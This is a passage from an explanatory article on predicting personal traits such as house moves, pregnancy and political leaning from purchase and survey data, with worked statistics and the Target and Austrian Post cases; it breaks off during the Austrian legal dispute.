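# Predicting personal traits from purchases: how group-level correlations are used to target individuals

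## How a model trained on some shoppers predicts others

Companies in marketing, lending and advertising commonly use purchases to predict personal traits such as pet ownership, income, pregnancy, political leaning and illness. A company starts with people it already knows something about, such as that they have a baby or have just moved house, and works out which purchases correlate with that fact. It then looks for the same purchases in everyone else's records. Retailers use the results to decide who gets a coupon. Data brokers, which collect and sell information about people, use them to fill mailing lists, and some lenders use them to set credit terms.

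Most of the people a model makes predictions about were not in its training data. The model gives each person a score, usually an estimated probability that they have the trait or will do something. A company can make money by using these scores across a million customers even if the scores are wrong about most of the individuals it picks out.

### Tying purchases to a person

A till receipt carries no name, so to learn anything about a shopper, a store has to link receipts from different visits, usually with a loyalty card. *From Public Data to Private Information* (Müller, 2009) describes the two files that a supermarket links through the card. The first records the customer's name, address, date of birth and gender, and often a phone number and email address. The second lists each item bought, with the date and time, any promotion and the means of payment. Together, the files make a very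 large table with a row for each person and a column for each kind of product.

The share of purchases made with a loyalty card varies by chain. At Kroger, one of the largest American grocery chains, customers use a loyalty card in more than 95% of transactions, according to Consumer Reports' *Inside Kroger's Secret Shopper Profiles*. At the Czech drugstore chain in *How Many Customers Does a Retail Store Have?* (2019), they used one for 69% of more than 50 million receipts.

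Refusing a loyalty card does not make a shopper anonymous. As Müller points out, a store can link purchases to a shopper through any card that identifies its holder, and a credit card does. When the supermarket chain Jewel gave up its loyalty cards, Chicago Booth's *Small Data* observed that collating a household's card payments at the store would yield very similar data. The payment company Adyen explains in its documentation how merchants can recognise a returning shopper from the payment and look up their earlier purchases. Online stores can do the same with the email address given at checkout.

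Müller considers most of this identification unnecessary, because a store can plan its shelves and prices from anonymous card numbers. That seems right for shelves, but a firm can't mail someone a leaflet using only an anonymous card number.

### Labels and training data

The analyst also needs some people for whom the answer is already known. Suppose a chain of home stores wants to find customers who will move house within three months. The analyst finds past customers who changed the address on their loyalty account and looks up what they bought in the weeks before the change. The analyst labels those records 1 and other customers' records 0. The labelled records are the training data.

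The group labeled 0 usually contains errors, since some of those customers moved and never told the shop. *A Deep Learning Approach for Imbalanced Tabular Data in Advertiser Prospecting* (Farhang, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in a working system at Postie, an American direct-mail company. The team labeled a client's existing customers 1 and a random sample of other Americans 0, and a commercial data provider supplied 734 features for each record. A few people in the random sample would surely become customers later, but the team accepted this error because customers are such a small part of the population.

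### Logistic regression

The standard formula for turning a record into a probability is logistic regression. Write p for the probability that a person has the trait. Stanford's *Logistic regression*, a set of teaching notes, gives the model in this form:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

The x's describe one shopper. For the home-store chain, x₁ could be 1 if the shopper bought packing tape this month and 0 otherwise, x₂ the same for paint, and so on through k products. Each β is a coefficient, or weight, that the analyst estimates from the training data. It is positive if the purchase goes with moving, negative if it goes with not moving, and near zero if it makes no difference. The intercept β₀ is the starting point for a shopper who bought none of the listed products.

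On the left is the logarithm of the odds. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The detour through odds has a practical reason: the sum on the right can come out as any number at all, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. Solving for p gives

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ))

For example, suppose β₀ is −4.5 and the weights are 1.6 for packing tape, 0.9 for paint, and −0.7 for a large order of frozen food. A shopper who buys none of these gets a score of about 1.1%. Buying tape and paint raises the sum to −2.0 and the score to 12%. Adding the frozen food, which few people buy just before emptying a freezer, lowers the score to 6.3%. The retailer Target predicted pregnancy in the same way, by combining several weak clues into one score.

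A computer searches for the weights that make the known labels in the training data as probable as possible. Any set of weights gives each person some probability of having his or her actual label, and the product of these probabilities over all the people is the likelihood. The computer adjusts the weights by a numerical method, such as Newton's, until the likelihood stops rising.

A weight describes a column's association with the outcome given the other columns in the model, so it can change sign when those columns change. The Stanford notes give an example from credit-card default. Students tend to carry higher balances, and people with high balances default more, so a model that uses only student status rates students as the greater risk. Among people with the same balance, though, students default less, so the weight for being a student turns negative when balance is added to the model.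 Neither model is wrong, but neither shows that being a student causes or prevents default.

Once the weights exist, scoring a new shopper takes only that shopper's own x's and the list of β's. Mühlhoff (2021), in *Predictive privacy*, divides the cycle into six steps, three before this point and three after. In the first three, a company collects labelled data, trains a model and distributes it, and it could then discard the training data. In the last three, the same company or a buyer of the model collects data on a new person, computes a probability and acts on it. A woman who joined the loyalty scheme last month and has never told the store about her housing plans gets a score from two of her own purchases and a relation that the analyst learned from strangers' data. This is why Mühlhoff regards privacy here as a collective matter. Many companies now prefer random forests and neural networks,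 which replace the weighted sum with a more complex calculation, but these models are still trained on one group of people and used to score another.

### Testing on people left out of the training

A model that uses hundreds of columns can fit its training data too well. If three of the movers happened to buy birdseed, for example, the model may give birdseed a weight that reflects only coincidence. To check for this, the analyst runs a held-out test, which means setting aside some labelled people before fitting, scoring them afterwards and comparing the scores with the labels.

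A common summary of the result is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the trait has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The University of Virginia Library's *ROC Curves and AUC for Models Used for Binary Classification* illustrates the limits of the measure with two models that score six houses for flood risk before a hurricane. Three of the houses flood. The first model gives those three 0.51 and the others 0.49, while the second spreads its scores from 0.99 down to 0.01. Both have an AUC of 1 because the measure depends only on the order of the scores.

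A model is calibrated if its scores are accurate as percentages, so that about 20% of the people it scores at 20% turn out to have the trait. Calibration is separate from how well the model distinguishes people who have the trait from people who don't. If 2% of a population will move, for example, a model that scores every shopper at 2% is calibrated but useless for choosing whom to target.

Some uses of a model require only that it rank people in the right order. Farhang and colleagues had four non-customers for every customer in their training data, so they gave each customer more weight when fitting the model. This raises the scores as if half the records belonged to customers, so the scores shouldn't be read as probabilities that someone is a customer. Postie wanted to rank the population, and the scores can still be used for that.

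### A list of 6,100 names

After scoring everyone, the company chooses a threshold, the score above which it will act. A lower threshold catches more people who have the trait, but also more who don't. In one of Postie's tests, on an apparel company, a random forest found 47% of the customers, and 48% of the people it flagged were customers. A neural network found 77% of the customers, but 38% of the people it flagged were customers. Farhang and colleagues preferred the neural network because they cared more about missing a customer than about wasting a letter. In live campaigns, the number of top-ranked people who get mail depends on the client's budget.

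Suppose 2% of 100,000 shoppers will move house, and the model, at the chosen threshold, flags 60% of these movers and 5% of everyone else. The 2% is the base rate, the share of the population that has the trait.

| | Will move | Will not move | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,200 | 4,900 | 6,100 |
| Not flagged | 800 | 93,100 | 93,900 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Of the 6,100 people on the list, 1,200 will move. The precision, meaning the share of flagged people who have the trait, is 19.7%, and about four in five people on the list are flagged by mistake. A random list of the same length would contain about 122 movers, because the base rate is 2%. Dividing precision by the base rate gives the lift, here 9.8, so movers are nearly ten times as common on the list as among all customers.

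Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well the model identifies shoppers who have the trait. The model classifies 94.3% of shoppers correctly, but a model that flagged nobody would classify 98% correctly, because only 2% have the trait.

The false flags outnumber the true ones because the people without the trait are so numerous, and 5% of a very large group is a lot of people. With b for the base rate, t for the share of people with the trait whom the model flags and f for the share of the others whom it flags,

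precision = b·t / ( b·t + (1 − b)·f )

The same model's precision changes with b. With t at 60% and f at 5%, precision would be 75% if 20% of shoppers were about to move, and 2.3% if 0.2% were.

This makes published precision figures easy to misread. Farhang and colleagues report test precision of between 39% and 66% for four companies, on test data in which one record in five belonged to a customer. The lift was therefore between about 2 and 3.3. The best result was for a women's lifestyle brand with 20,035 customers, where the model found 90% of them. The reported figures imply that it also flagged about 12% of the non-customers. Across a population of 300 million, the same cut-off would flag some 35 million people, of whom about 18,000 would be customers, a precision of about 0.05%. In practice, the firm mails only people at the top of the ranking. But in the study's live mailings for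 two other companies, purchases came to between 0.15% and 3.24% of the letters sent. Part of the gap between these rates and the test precision arises because the test measured whether a person was on the customer list, while the mailings measured whether a household bought something within a set period after the letter.

### Why a mostly wrong list makes money

Suppose each leaflet costs $1 to print and post. A leaflet sent to someone about to move brings in an average profit of $12 before that cost, and one sent to anyone else brings in nothing. Mailing all 100,000 shoppers costs $100,000 and earns $24,000. Mailing the 6,100 costs $6,100 and earns $14,400, a profit of $8,300. On these figures, mailing any list with a precision above one in twelve makes a profit, so this list could be much less precise and still be profitable.

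This calculation ignores that some movers would have visited the store anyway. A firm can only find out how many by withholding the leaflet from some movers at random. If half of the $12 would have come in without the leaflet, the profit falls to $1,100.

The marketer can forecast the profit without knowing who will move. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) defines predictions for a finite set of events as calibrated when they add up to the number of events that occur. If the model is calibrated on the list of 6,100, their scores add up to about 1,200, the number who will move. Each mover is worth $11 after postage and each non-mover costs $1, so the marketer can calculate the profit from that total.

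For the profit forecast to be correct, the predictions have to be calibrated separately within each group of events that carry the same payoff. If people moving into large houses spent five times as much as other movers, and the model overestimated their number and underestimated the number of other movers by the same amount, the predicted total of movers would be right but the profit forecast would be too high. Höltgen shows that approximate calibration is enough for an approximately correct forecast, which is about what a marketer can hope for.

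All of this depends on errors doing little harm. A mistaken leaflet costs the sender a dollar, and the recipient can simply throw it away. When a company uses a score to lower someone's credit limit, its overall results can look just as good, but each error harms the person it misjudged.

### What a score leaves open about one person

If the 12% score for the shopper who bought tape and paint is perfectly calibrated, 120 of 1,000 such shoppers move. That 12% is the rate for the whole group, and smaller groups within it can have different rates. If 400 of the 1,000 rent, for example, 90 of those renters might move, compared with 30 of the 600 owners. The rate for her group is then 22.5% if she rents and 5% if she owns. All three rates are correct, and taking her age or the length of her lease into account would produce more.

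Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) uses it to dispute a common claim in writing on fair algorithms, that a score calibrated within groups such as race or sex "means the same thing" for every individual. Hu argues that a person belongs to many groups, and that calibration within one of them does not justify a conclusion about an individual member. A company can't fix this by calibrating its model within every group, because only a perfect predictor could meet that standard. The people any other model is wrong about also form a group, and its scores are not calibrated for that group.

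More data does not settle which group an analyst should use to predict a shopper's traits. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) explains that an analyst can measure how often an outcome occurs in a large enough group but cannot measure a single person's probability. In medicine, *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) reviews cases in which valid methods using different risk factors gave the same patient very different risks. Two retailers with equally sound models could likewise give the same shopper probabilities of 5% and 22.5%.

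Höltgen argues that there is no single true probability to find. Every probability depends on a way of simplifying a situation and a way of turning that simplification into a prediction, and it is useful when it is calibrated on the set of events that somebody cares about. This view suits the marketer, who cares about 6,100 people as a group, better than the shopper, who cares about one person.

A marketer can mail a shopper who has a 12% chance of moving without claiming that she will move. Mühlhoff calls the step from a probability to a decision the prediction gap, where the company bets on one outcome and treats the person accordingly. The bet may be sensible. A problem arises if the database then stores only the entry "mover" and the company sells the names as a segment (a named list of people predicted to share a trait), because the buyer cannot tell a shopper who scored 12% from one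 who scored 90%. Mühlhoff would have companies show people the probability before acting on it, so that they could dispute it. Showing it to buyers of the lists would also help.

### When the learned relation fails

Applying a relation learned from some shoppers to others assumes that the labelled shoppers represent the rest, and often they do not. The home-store chain learned from movers who updated their loyalty accounts, and they may be its most organised or most devoted customers. People without a card may shop differently. The researchers who prepared the Czech drugstore data removed cardholders who visited more than 15 times a month, because they believed that nobody without a card shopped that often. Testing a model on held-out shoppers does not reveal this problem if they come from the same unrepresentative pool, as they usually do.

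A model can become less accurate when the mix of shoppers changes, which statisticians call covariate shift, or when the same purchase comes to indicate something else, which they call concept shift. Opening a store in a student district can cause covariate shift. An example of concept shift would be packing tape that used to suggest a shopper was moving house, but became a weaker sign of this once many people in the neighbourhood started selling old clothes online.

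In *Targeting Prospective Customers*, Simester, Timoshenko and Zoumpoulis (2020) studied how much such problems matter when a firm looks for new customers. They trained seven machine-learning methods on one large field experiment with promotions and tested the resulting targeting policies in a second. The model-driven methods did better when the training data were good, but they lost this advantage under covariate shift, under concept shift, and when the data were too coarse or too imbalanced. These methods draw more information from the training data, so their performance drops more when the data no longer match the setting where the firm applies them. An AUC measured on past customers is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will predict this year's customers.

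A third kind of failure occurs when a shopper differs from others who buy the same things. A caretaker who has lived in the same flat for twenty years buys tape and paint every month for work, and the formula gives her the same 12% as everyone else with those purchases. Mühlhoff describes the general risk as one of induction, in which a rule that held for every case so far can fail on the next one. Another column, such as one for regular bulk purchases, might separate caretakers from movers, but someone else would then be the exception. Fresh data and a better sample can reduce the first two kinds of failure. A score of 12% already allows for the third, since it means that 88 of every 100 people who get it are not going to move.

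### Three terms from European law

Many disputes about such scores use legal terms from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A purchase history filed under a loyalty number counts as personal data if someone can trace the number to its holder.

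Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their economic situation, health, preferences or behaviour. Scoring shoppers on how likely they are to move house is profiling, even if the score is wrong.

Special category data covers racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life, sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. The regulation forbids companies from processing it unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

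## Target's pregnancy score

The best-known case of a company predicting a private trait from purchases is Target's, an American chain that sells groceries, clothes, toys and furniture. *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (Duhigg, 2012), a New York Times Magazine article, describes how Andrew Pole, a statistician at Target, built a pregnancy score. Most retellings centre on the article's anecdote about a father who learns from Target's coupons that his teenage daughter is pregnant. The evidence that the model existed is much stronger than the evidence for the anecdote.

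In 2002, soon after Pole started at Target, two colleagues from marketing asked him whether he could tell that a customer was pregnant "even if she didn't want us to know". People mostly buy soap and toilet paper out of habit, so promotions rarely change where they shop. Research from the 1980s, which Duhigg cites, had found that these habits are more likely to change around events such as a marriage, a divorce or a house move, and Target's marketers believed that a birth had the largest effect. But American birth records are usually public, so new parents hear from many companies at once. Target wanted to reach women in the second trimester, before its competitors knew about the baby. It expected that parents who came in for nappies would soon buy their groceries there too.

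### From the baby registry to a mailing list

Target assigned a code, the Guest ID, to each shopper it could identify, and used it to link the shopper's card payments, coupons, refunds, survey answers, opened emails and website visits. The data on which shoppers were pregnant came from its baby-shower registry, a wish list that expectant parents set up for friends and relatives. Women on the registry had told Target their due dates. An analyst can count back from a due date to match a woman's purchases to weeks of her pregnancy, including purchases she made before she registered.

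Pole's team found that women on the registry bought more unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester. Some time in the first 20 weeks, they stocked up on supplements such as calcium, magnesium and zinc. Sudden purchases of scent-free soap, extra-large bags of cotton balls, hand sanitiser and washcloths suggested that the birth was near. The team analysed purchases of about 25 products together to give each shopper a pregnancy score and an estimated due date. Duhigg does not give the formula.

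Pole then scored every regular female shopper in Target's national database and produced a list of tens of thousands who were probably pregnant. The size of the list is hard to interpret without knowing how many women he scored. If he scored 10 million and 2% were pregnant, that would be 200,000 pregnant women. A list of 50,000 could then be entirely correct and still miss three quarters of them, or half the women on it might not be pregnant.

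The registry was a convenient source of labels, but the women on it had chosen to tell Target about their pregnancies, and the marketers wanted to find women who had not. A woman who is hiding a pregnancy, or who has not decided whether to continue it, may not be buying washcloths yet. Errors also arise because people shop for each other. A woman who buys lotion and vitamins for her pregnant sister raises her own score. *Uncovering food purchase behaviors and their shifts using Hidden Markov Modeling*, which analyses Finnish loyalty-card records, cautions that the purchases on a card probably reflect a whole household and leave out what the household buys at other chains.

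Before using the list widely, the marketing department mailed different combinations of advertisements to a small random sample of the women on it. An executive told Duhigg that some reacted badly, so Target began placing the baby products among things pregnant women would never buy. An advertisement for a lawn mower ran next to one for nappies, and a coupon for wineglasses next to one for infant clothes. A woman who assumed everyone on her street had received the same booklet would use the coupons.

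Mühlhoff proposes that companies show people a prediction before acting on it. Target did the opposite by disguising its predictions in a mix of offers, which also hid its mistakes. A woman who was not pregnant would see only an odd mix of offers and have no reason to complain, so Target could not conclude from a lack of complaints that its list was accurate.

### Combining weak signals

None of the 25 products is strong evidence of pregnancy by itself, because plenty of people who are not pregnant buy lotion, for example. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence as the number of times more common a purchase is among people with the trait than among people without it. If 12% of pregnant shoppers buy unscented lotion in a given month and 4% of other shoppers do, the ratio is 3.

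Bayes' rule says how to update a probability with such evidence. In terms of odds, it is a multiplication:

odds after the purchases = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₖ

Suppose 2% of the women in the database are pregnant, so the odds that a given woman is pregnant are 1 to 49 before her purchases are considered. One woman in the database buys four products with likelihood ratios of 3, 2.5, 4 and 2.

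| Purchase | Likelihood ratio | Product so far | Probability of pregnancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 | 2.0% |
| Unscented lotion | 3 | 3 | 5.8% |
| Scent-free soap | 2.5 | 7.5 | 13.3% |
| Mineral supplements | 4 | 30 | 38.0% |
| Large bag of cotton balls | 2 | 60 | 55.0% |

The final odds are 60 to 49, which is a probability of 60/109, or about 55%. These inputs are invented for illustration, since Target has published neither its base rate nor any likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum like the one in logistic regression.

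The 55% is probably too high, because multiplying the ratios is valid only if the purchases are independent both among pregnant women and among everyone else. Lotion and soap purchases probably aren't. People with sensitive skin buy both without being pregnant, so soap adds little evidence of pregnancy once someone has bought lotion. Suppose that 60% of pregnant lotion buyers also buy the soap, as do half of other lotion buyers. Then 7.2% of pregnant women and 2% of other women buy both, a ratio of 3.6 instead of the 7.5 obtained by multiplying 3 by 2.5. When the supplements and cotton balls are included, the combined ratio falls from 60 to 28.8, and the probability of pregnancy falls from 55% to 37%.

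Correlation can strengthen the evidence. If hardly anyone except pregnant women bought the two products together, the pair's combined ratio would be higher than 7.5. But purchases that share a cause other than pregnancy, such as sensitive skin or a sale on toiletries, are common, and multiplying their ratios counts the same evidence twice. A logistic regression fitted to all 25 products at once partly corrects for this double counting.

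The calculation also leaves out the products she didn't buy. If 88% of pregnant women and 96% of others don't buy lotion in a given month, not buying it has a likelihood ratio of about 0.92. This lowers the odds of pregnancy only slightly, but a shopper who bought four of the 25 products did not buy the other 21. If all 21 had the same purchase rates as lotion and were independent, their absence would multiply the odds by about 0.16 and lower the probability from 55% to about 16%.

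### What an 87% score would require

The only probability in the article comes from a Target employee's description to Duhigg of a fictional shopper, Jenny Ward, who is 23 and lives in Atlanta. In March she buys cocoa-butter lotion, a purse big enough to serve as a nappy bag, zinc and magnesium supplements and a bright blue rug. There is, "say", an 87% chance that she is pregnant and due in late August. The figure is illustrative, not a test result or a claim about the model's precision.

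A probability of 87% means odds of 87 to 13, or about 6.7 to 1. If the odds start at 1 to 49, the combined likelihood ratio has to be 6.7 × 49, or about 330, which means her basket would have to be about 330 times as common among pregnant women as among other women. If 3.3% of pregnant shoppers bought that combination, no more than one in 10,000 of the others could have bought it.

If buying the rug is unrelated to pregnancy, the lotion, the purse and the supplements need an average likelihood ratio of about 6.9 each, even if they are fully independent. The required ratio is lower if pregnancy is more common in the starting group. For example, if 5% of the women of Jenny's age in the database were pregnant, a combined ratio of about 127 would be enough for a score of 87%. A timely sequence of purchases might also be stronger evidence than the same items scattered over a year. So a score of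 87% is possible for a few shoppers whose purchases are unusually strong evidence of pregnancy, but an ordinary trip for lotion and vitamins would not produce one.

### The father and his daughter

According to Duhigg, about a year after Pole created the model, a man walked into a Target store outside Minneapolis with coupons for baby clothes and cribs. Target had sent them to his daughter, who was still at school, and he asked whether the company was trying to encourage her to get pregnant. The manager apologised, then phoned a few days later to apologise again. By then the father had spoken to his daughter and learned that she was due in August, and he apologised to the manager.

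Duhigg's source is an unnamed employee who took part in the conversation. Duhigg does not identify the family, the store or the year, and he gives no details of the daughter's purchases or her score. He also reports no record showing that the model had selected her for the mailing. Later versions have added errors. *Incident 170* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI, places the family in Atlanta, which in the article is the home of the fictional Jenny Ward.

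In *Target didn't figure out a teen girl was pregnant* (2020), an essay that the AI Incident Database reprints, Colin Fraser doubts that the conversation took place, but admits that nobody can know. His better argument assumes that it did. If Target had mailed maternity coupons at random, some would still have reached pregnant teenagers whose fathers didn't know. If 2% of women are pregnant, a random mailing to 100,000 women reaches about 2,000 who are. Target might also have sent the flyer to every customer during a sale on nappies.

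Even if the model did select the daughter, one correct mailing does not show how many other women it wrongly flagged as pregnant or how many pregnant women it missed. Fraser points out that the women it missed got no coupons, so their fathers had nothing to complain about. A father whose daughter was not pregnant might have made the same complaint and received the same apology, but nobody would have retold the story as proof that the model could predict pregnancy.

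Fraser lists the questions that a reporter should have asked, including what the model's precision was and what share of all pregnant customers it found (the recall). The essay uses "false positive rate" for the share of flagged women who are not pregnant, but statisticians usually use the term for the share of non-pregnant women whom the model flags. The two rates can differ greatly, as they did in the house-moving example.

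Eric Siegel, who chairs the conference series Predictive Analytics World, raises another objection. According to Machine Learning Times' *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?*, he argues that Target disguised its baby offers so that a mailing would not attract this kind of attention. This makes the story less likely but does not rule it out. Duhigg does not say when the disguise began, and the daughter's coupons could have come before then or from one of the trial mailings.

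A correct prediction can also cause harm when it becomes out of date. In *The internet still thinks I'm pregnant*, Pittman (2016) described how marketing continued to treat her as pregnant after an early miscarriage. She had told almost no one about the pregnancy before she lost it. A system like Target's is prone to this error because it estimates a due date and times its coupons to the stages that should follow. After a miscarriage, a woman may stop buying baby products, and a store can easily mistake that for shopping elsewhere.

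### What remains credible

The strongest evidence that the model existed is that Pole described it in public 16 months before the article appeared. He did so in a keynote talk at Predictive Analytics World, *How Target Gets the Most out of Its Guest Data* (Pole, 2010), when he was a senior manager with a team of 40 people in the United States and India. Siegel, who had invited him, recalls in Machine Learning Times that the pregnancy project came up towards the end and that the audience did not react. Siegel later pointed Duhigg to the video of the talk and introduced him to Pole.

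The talk also produced the only performance figure to emerge from Target. According to Abbott Analytics' *Predictive Analytics World Had the Target Story First* (2012), the model increased the number of women Target knew or suspected to be pregnant by 30% over those it already knew about from the registry and other disclosures. If 100,000 women had told the company, the model would have added another 30,000. The figure measures how much the model extended the mailing list, not how many of the added women were pregnant.

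When Duhigg sent Target a summary of his reporting, the company replied that "almost all of your statements contain inaccurate information" but declined to say which ones. It added that it complied with all federal and state laws, including those on protected health information. Given Pole's talk, Target was probably not denying that the model existed, but details that come from unnamed employees are less certain.

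There is little evidence of how much money the score made Target. Duhigg writes that sales of mother-and-baby products "exploded" after the new advertising began, but Target did not publish sales for that department. He instead cites the growth in Target's total revenue, from $44 billion in 2002 to $67 billion in 2010, but that growth also depended on new stores, prices and everything else Target sold.

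Duhigg ends with an informal test. On a trip to Minneapolis, when he had a nine-month-old baby at home, he bought some dummies with his other shopping and received no baby coupons at the till. He explains that Target's computers had detected that he was travelling on business. That may be right, but one packet of dummies may also have been too little evidence, or the till may not have used the score. No result could count against the model if coupons are taken as proof that it works and their absence as proof that it is even more sophisticated.

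Neither Duhigg's article nor the accounts of Pole's talk give an accuracy figure for the score, and Target seems never to have published one. The case is therefore good evidence that a large retailer predicted pregnancy from purchases and acted on the predictions, but it does not show how often they were right.

### Published models of pregnancy and parenthood

Researchers have since published models that predict births or parenthood from spending. In *Leveraging fine-grained transaction data for customer life event predictions*, de Caigny, Coussement and de Bock (2020) used a year of debit payments from a large European financial company. The data covered about 60 million payments from about 132,000 customers to more than 1.5 million recipients. Their method treats customers as similar if they pay the same recipients, so no one has to decide in advance which shops matter. A customer whose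 payments resemble those of people who had a baby gets a higher score.

The model predicted the birth of a child, and three other life events, significantly better than random guessing. It did best when the team combined payments with customer data such as age, and when it accounted for how recently, how often and how much a customer had paid each recipient. But with so many customers, even a modest improvement on guessing can be statistically significant. The result shows that payments carry information about births, but not that a bank can tell which customers are expecting.

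*Detecting and analysing changes in consumer behaviour during life events* (Darler, 2019) comes closer to Target's problem. Darler's *Using Transaction Data To Understand Consumer Behaviour During Life Events* describes the data, which came from a multinational health and beauty retailer and covered 3.4 million customers who bought about 650 million items between 2006 and 2015. An algorithm searched new parents' purchases for the points at which their shopping changed, and a second step predicted which stage a new customer had reached. Parenthood divided into as many as seven stages, which varied between demographic groups and matched neither the trimesters of pregnancy nor the stages that marketing experts expected. Target's marketers had asked for women in the second trimester, but shopping may change at other times.

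Online shops have an easier task because customers often type in what the shop is trying to predict. A model for Taobao, the Chinese shopping site, estimated the age of a shopper's baby partly from searches such as "3-year-old baby clothes". BestHub's *Can Machine Learning Predict Baby Life Stages to Boost E‑Commerce Recommendations?* reports up to 15% higher accuracy and up to 21.76% better recall than a baseline that ignored the shopper's earlier behaviour. These gains are hard to judge without the baseline's scores, since a recall of 40% would rise to only about 49%. In Britain, eBay was selling this kind of prediction to other companies by 2015. RetailWire's *EBay predicts parents' purchases* (2015) describes a tool that let brands target "expectants" and separated parents from people buying gifts.

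Data that people record about their own fertility can be more informative than purchases. *Predicting pregnancy using large-scale data from a women's health tracking mobile application* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2018) used 79 million entries from 65,276 women using Clue, an app for tracking menstrual cycles. Women in the top tenth of predicted probabilities had an 89% chance of becoming pregnant over six cycles, compared with 27% in the bottom tenth. Even the bottom tenth's rate was far above the 2% in the example, so reaching 89% here required much less evidence than reaching Jenny Ward's 87%.

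*Births are difficult to predict* (2026) reports the results of a contest in which 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. The contest scored entries by F1, a kind of average of recall (the share of future parents a model found) and precision (the share of people it flagged who were future parents) that is low if either is low. The best entry reached 0.76 with survey answers and 0.59 with the government's population registers. Advanced methods did no better than classical ones such as logistic regression. Based on simulations of chance in conception and pregnancy, the paper estimates that even an ideal model could reach only about 0.86 to 0.94 on the survey data.

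Most of the births in that contest were to people who had not yet conceived when the researchers made their predictions. Target was looking for women who were already pregnant and whose shopping had changed as a result, so the role of chance in conceiving did not limit its score in the same way. But being pregnant on a given day is much less common among shoppers than having a baby within three years, so an equally good model would have lower precision on Target's database.

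## Austrian Post's estimates of party preference

Austrian Post (Österreichische Post), the country's main postal company, estimated people's party preferences by giving each person the average figure for people of similar age, education, income and place of residence. Unlike the pregnancy score, which Target calculated from each woman's own purchases, these estimates used no data on the person's own behavior. Austrian courts then had to decide whether such a figure is information about the person or only about the group.

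### From a survey to a rating for each person

Austrian Post also held a licence to trade in addresses and sold mailing lists to advertisers. The fullest account of its method is in *TE Vwgh Erkenntnis 2021/12/14 Ro 2021/04/0007* (2021), a judgment of Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof. From 2017, polling institutes ran anonymous surveys for the company. They recorded respondents' age, education, income and place of residence, and asked about their interest in election advertising from the political parties.

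The company used these characteristics, which also included religious affiliation according to the court's description, to form marketing groups. For each group, it combined the survey answers with regional election results to calculate how likely a member was to be interested in advertising from each of five parties. It then assigned named people to the groups and gave them their group's figures. The file held each person's name, address and date of birth, and could include a rating of their affinity to each party as "very low", "low", "high" or "very high". The company did not ask these people for consent.

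Austrian Post profiled about 2.2 million people, roughly a quarter of the population, and sold some of the data, according to the GRC Report's *Austrian High Court Upholds €13 Million GDPR Fine Over Political Profiling*. The buyers were political parties that wanted to avoid sending leaflets to people who would not read them.

The company probably needed the election results because a survey has too few respondents for so many groups. Five age bands, four levels of education, four income bands and 100 districts would make 8,000 groups, so a survey of 10,000 people would have about one respondent in each. Even a random sample of 100 people from a group in which 40% are interested in a party will usually give a figure anywhere between 30% and 50%. Election results cover everyone who voted, but they count votes, not interest in advertising, and only for whole districts. The judgment does not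 give the formula that combined the survey with the election results.

It also does not explain how the company knew the education and income of people who did not take the survey. If the company estimated these from their addresses, it must have put some people in the wrong group.

### One figure for 1,000 people

Suppose one marketing group consists of 1,000 women aged 30 to 44 who live in the same city and have degrees and middle incomes. Of these women, 400 are interested in advertising from Party A, so the estimate for each of the 1,000 is 40%. This estimate is calibrated, but because it is the same for every woman in the group, using it to pick out the 400 is no better than guessing.

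The figure is still useful for comparing this group with others. If 16% of all adults are interested in Party A, the group's lift is 2.5. Out of 1,000 letters, the party would waste 600 if it wrote to this group and about 840 if it wrote to random adults.

Turning the percentage into a rating hides it from buyers, as the entry "mover" did in the house-moving example. The judgment does not give the cut-offs. If the company rated a group "high" when its figure was more than twice the national average, all 1,000 women would have a "high" affinity to Party A, although most of them have no interest in its advertising.

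### The ecological fallacy

An ecological fallacy is a mistaken inference about individuals from data about groups. In its classic form, someone finds a pattern across areas and assumes it also holds among the people who live there.

| | Graduates | Graduates who vote for Party A | Others who vote for Party A | Party A's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| District 1 | 200 | 20 (10%) | 200 (25%) | 22% |
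| District 2 | 600 | 240 (40%) | 220 (55%) | 46% |

In both districts, graduates are less likely than other voters to support Party A. Across the two districts, 32.5% of graduates and 35% of the others vote for it. Something about District 2 other than its number of graduates, such as a popular local candidate, raises the party's vote in both groups. An analyst who has only the number of graduates and the election result for each district will see that Party A does much better where there are more graduates. A straight line through the two results predicts 70% for the party in a district of graduates and 10% in a district without any, so the analyst may conclude that graduates favour it.

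If an analyst knows only that a woman belongs to the group of 1,000, 40% is the right probability that she is interested in Party A, so giving her the group's rate does not by itself commit the fallacy. It would be a mistake to conclude that she is interested, or that each of the 1,000 women is mildly interested. It is also a mistake to use a large group's rate for a smaller group within it. An analyst who gave every voter in District 2 the district's 46% would overestimate support among graduates by 6 percentage points and underestimate it among non-graduates by 9.

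Austrian Post's survey recorded education and interest in advertising for the same people, so the company could see directly how the two were related. The election results did not show who had voted for which party, so using them risked the fallacy. How much they distorted the figures depends on how much weight the company gave them. A follow-up survey of people with "high" ratings would have shown how many were interested, but the judgment mentions no such test.

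### Whether a group's figure is personal data

Austria's Data Protection Authority opened an inquiry in January 2019, after press reports that Austrian Post was selling data on people's political leanings. A month later, the authority ordered the company to stop processing the party affinities and delete them. The company replied that the affinities were not personal data, so the GDPR did not apply to them. It argued that each figure described an anonymous marketing group, and that placing someone in the group produced at most a supposition about that person. It said that if this were personal data, nobody could publish election results, because readers can also use those to assign people to groups of voters.

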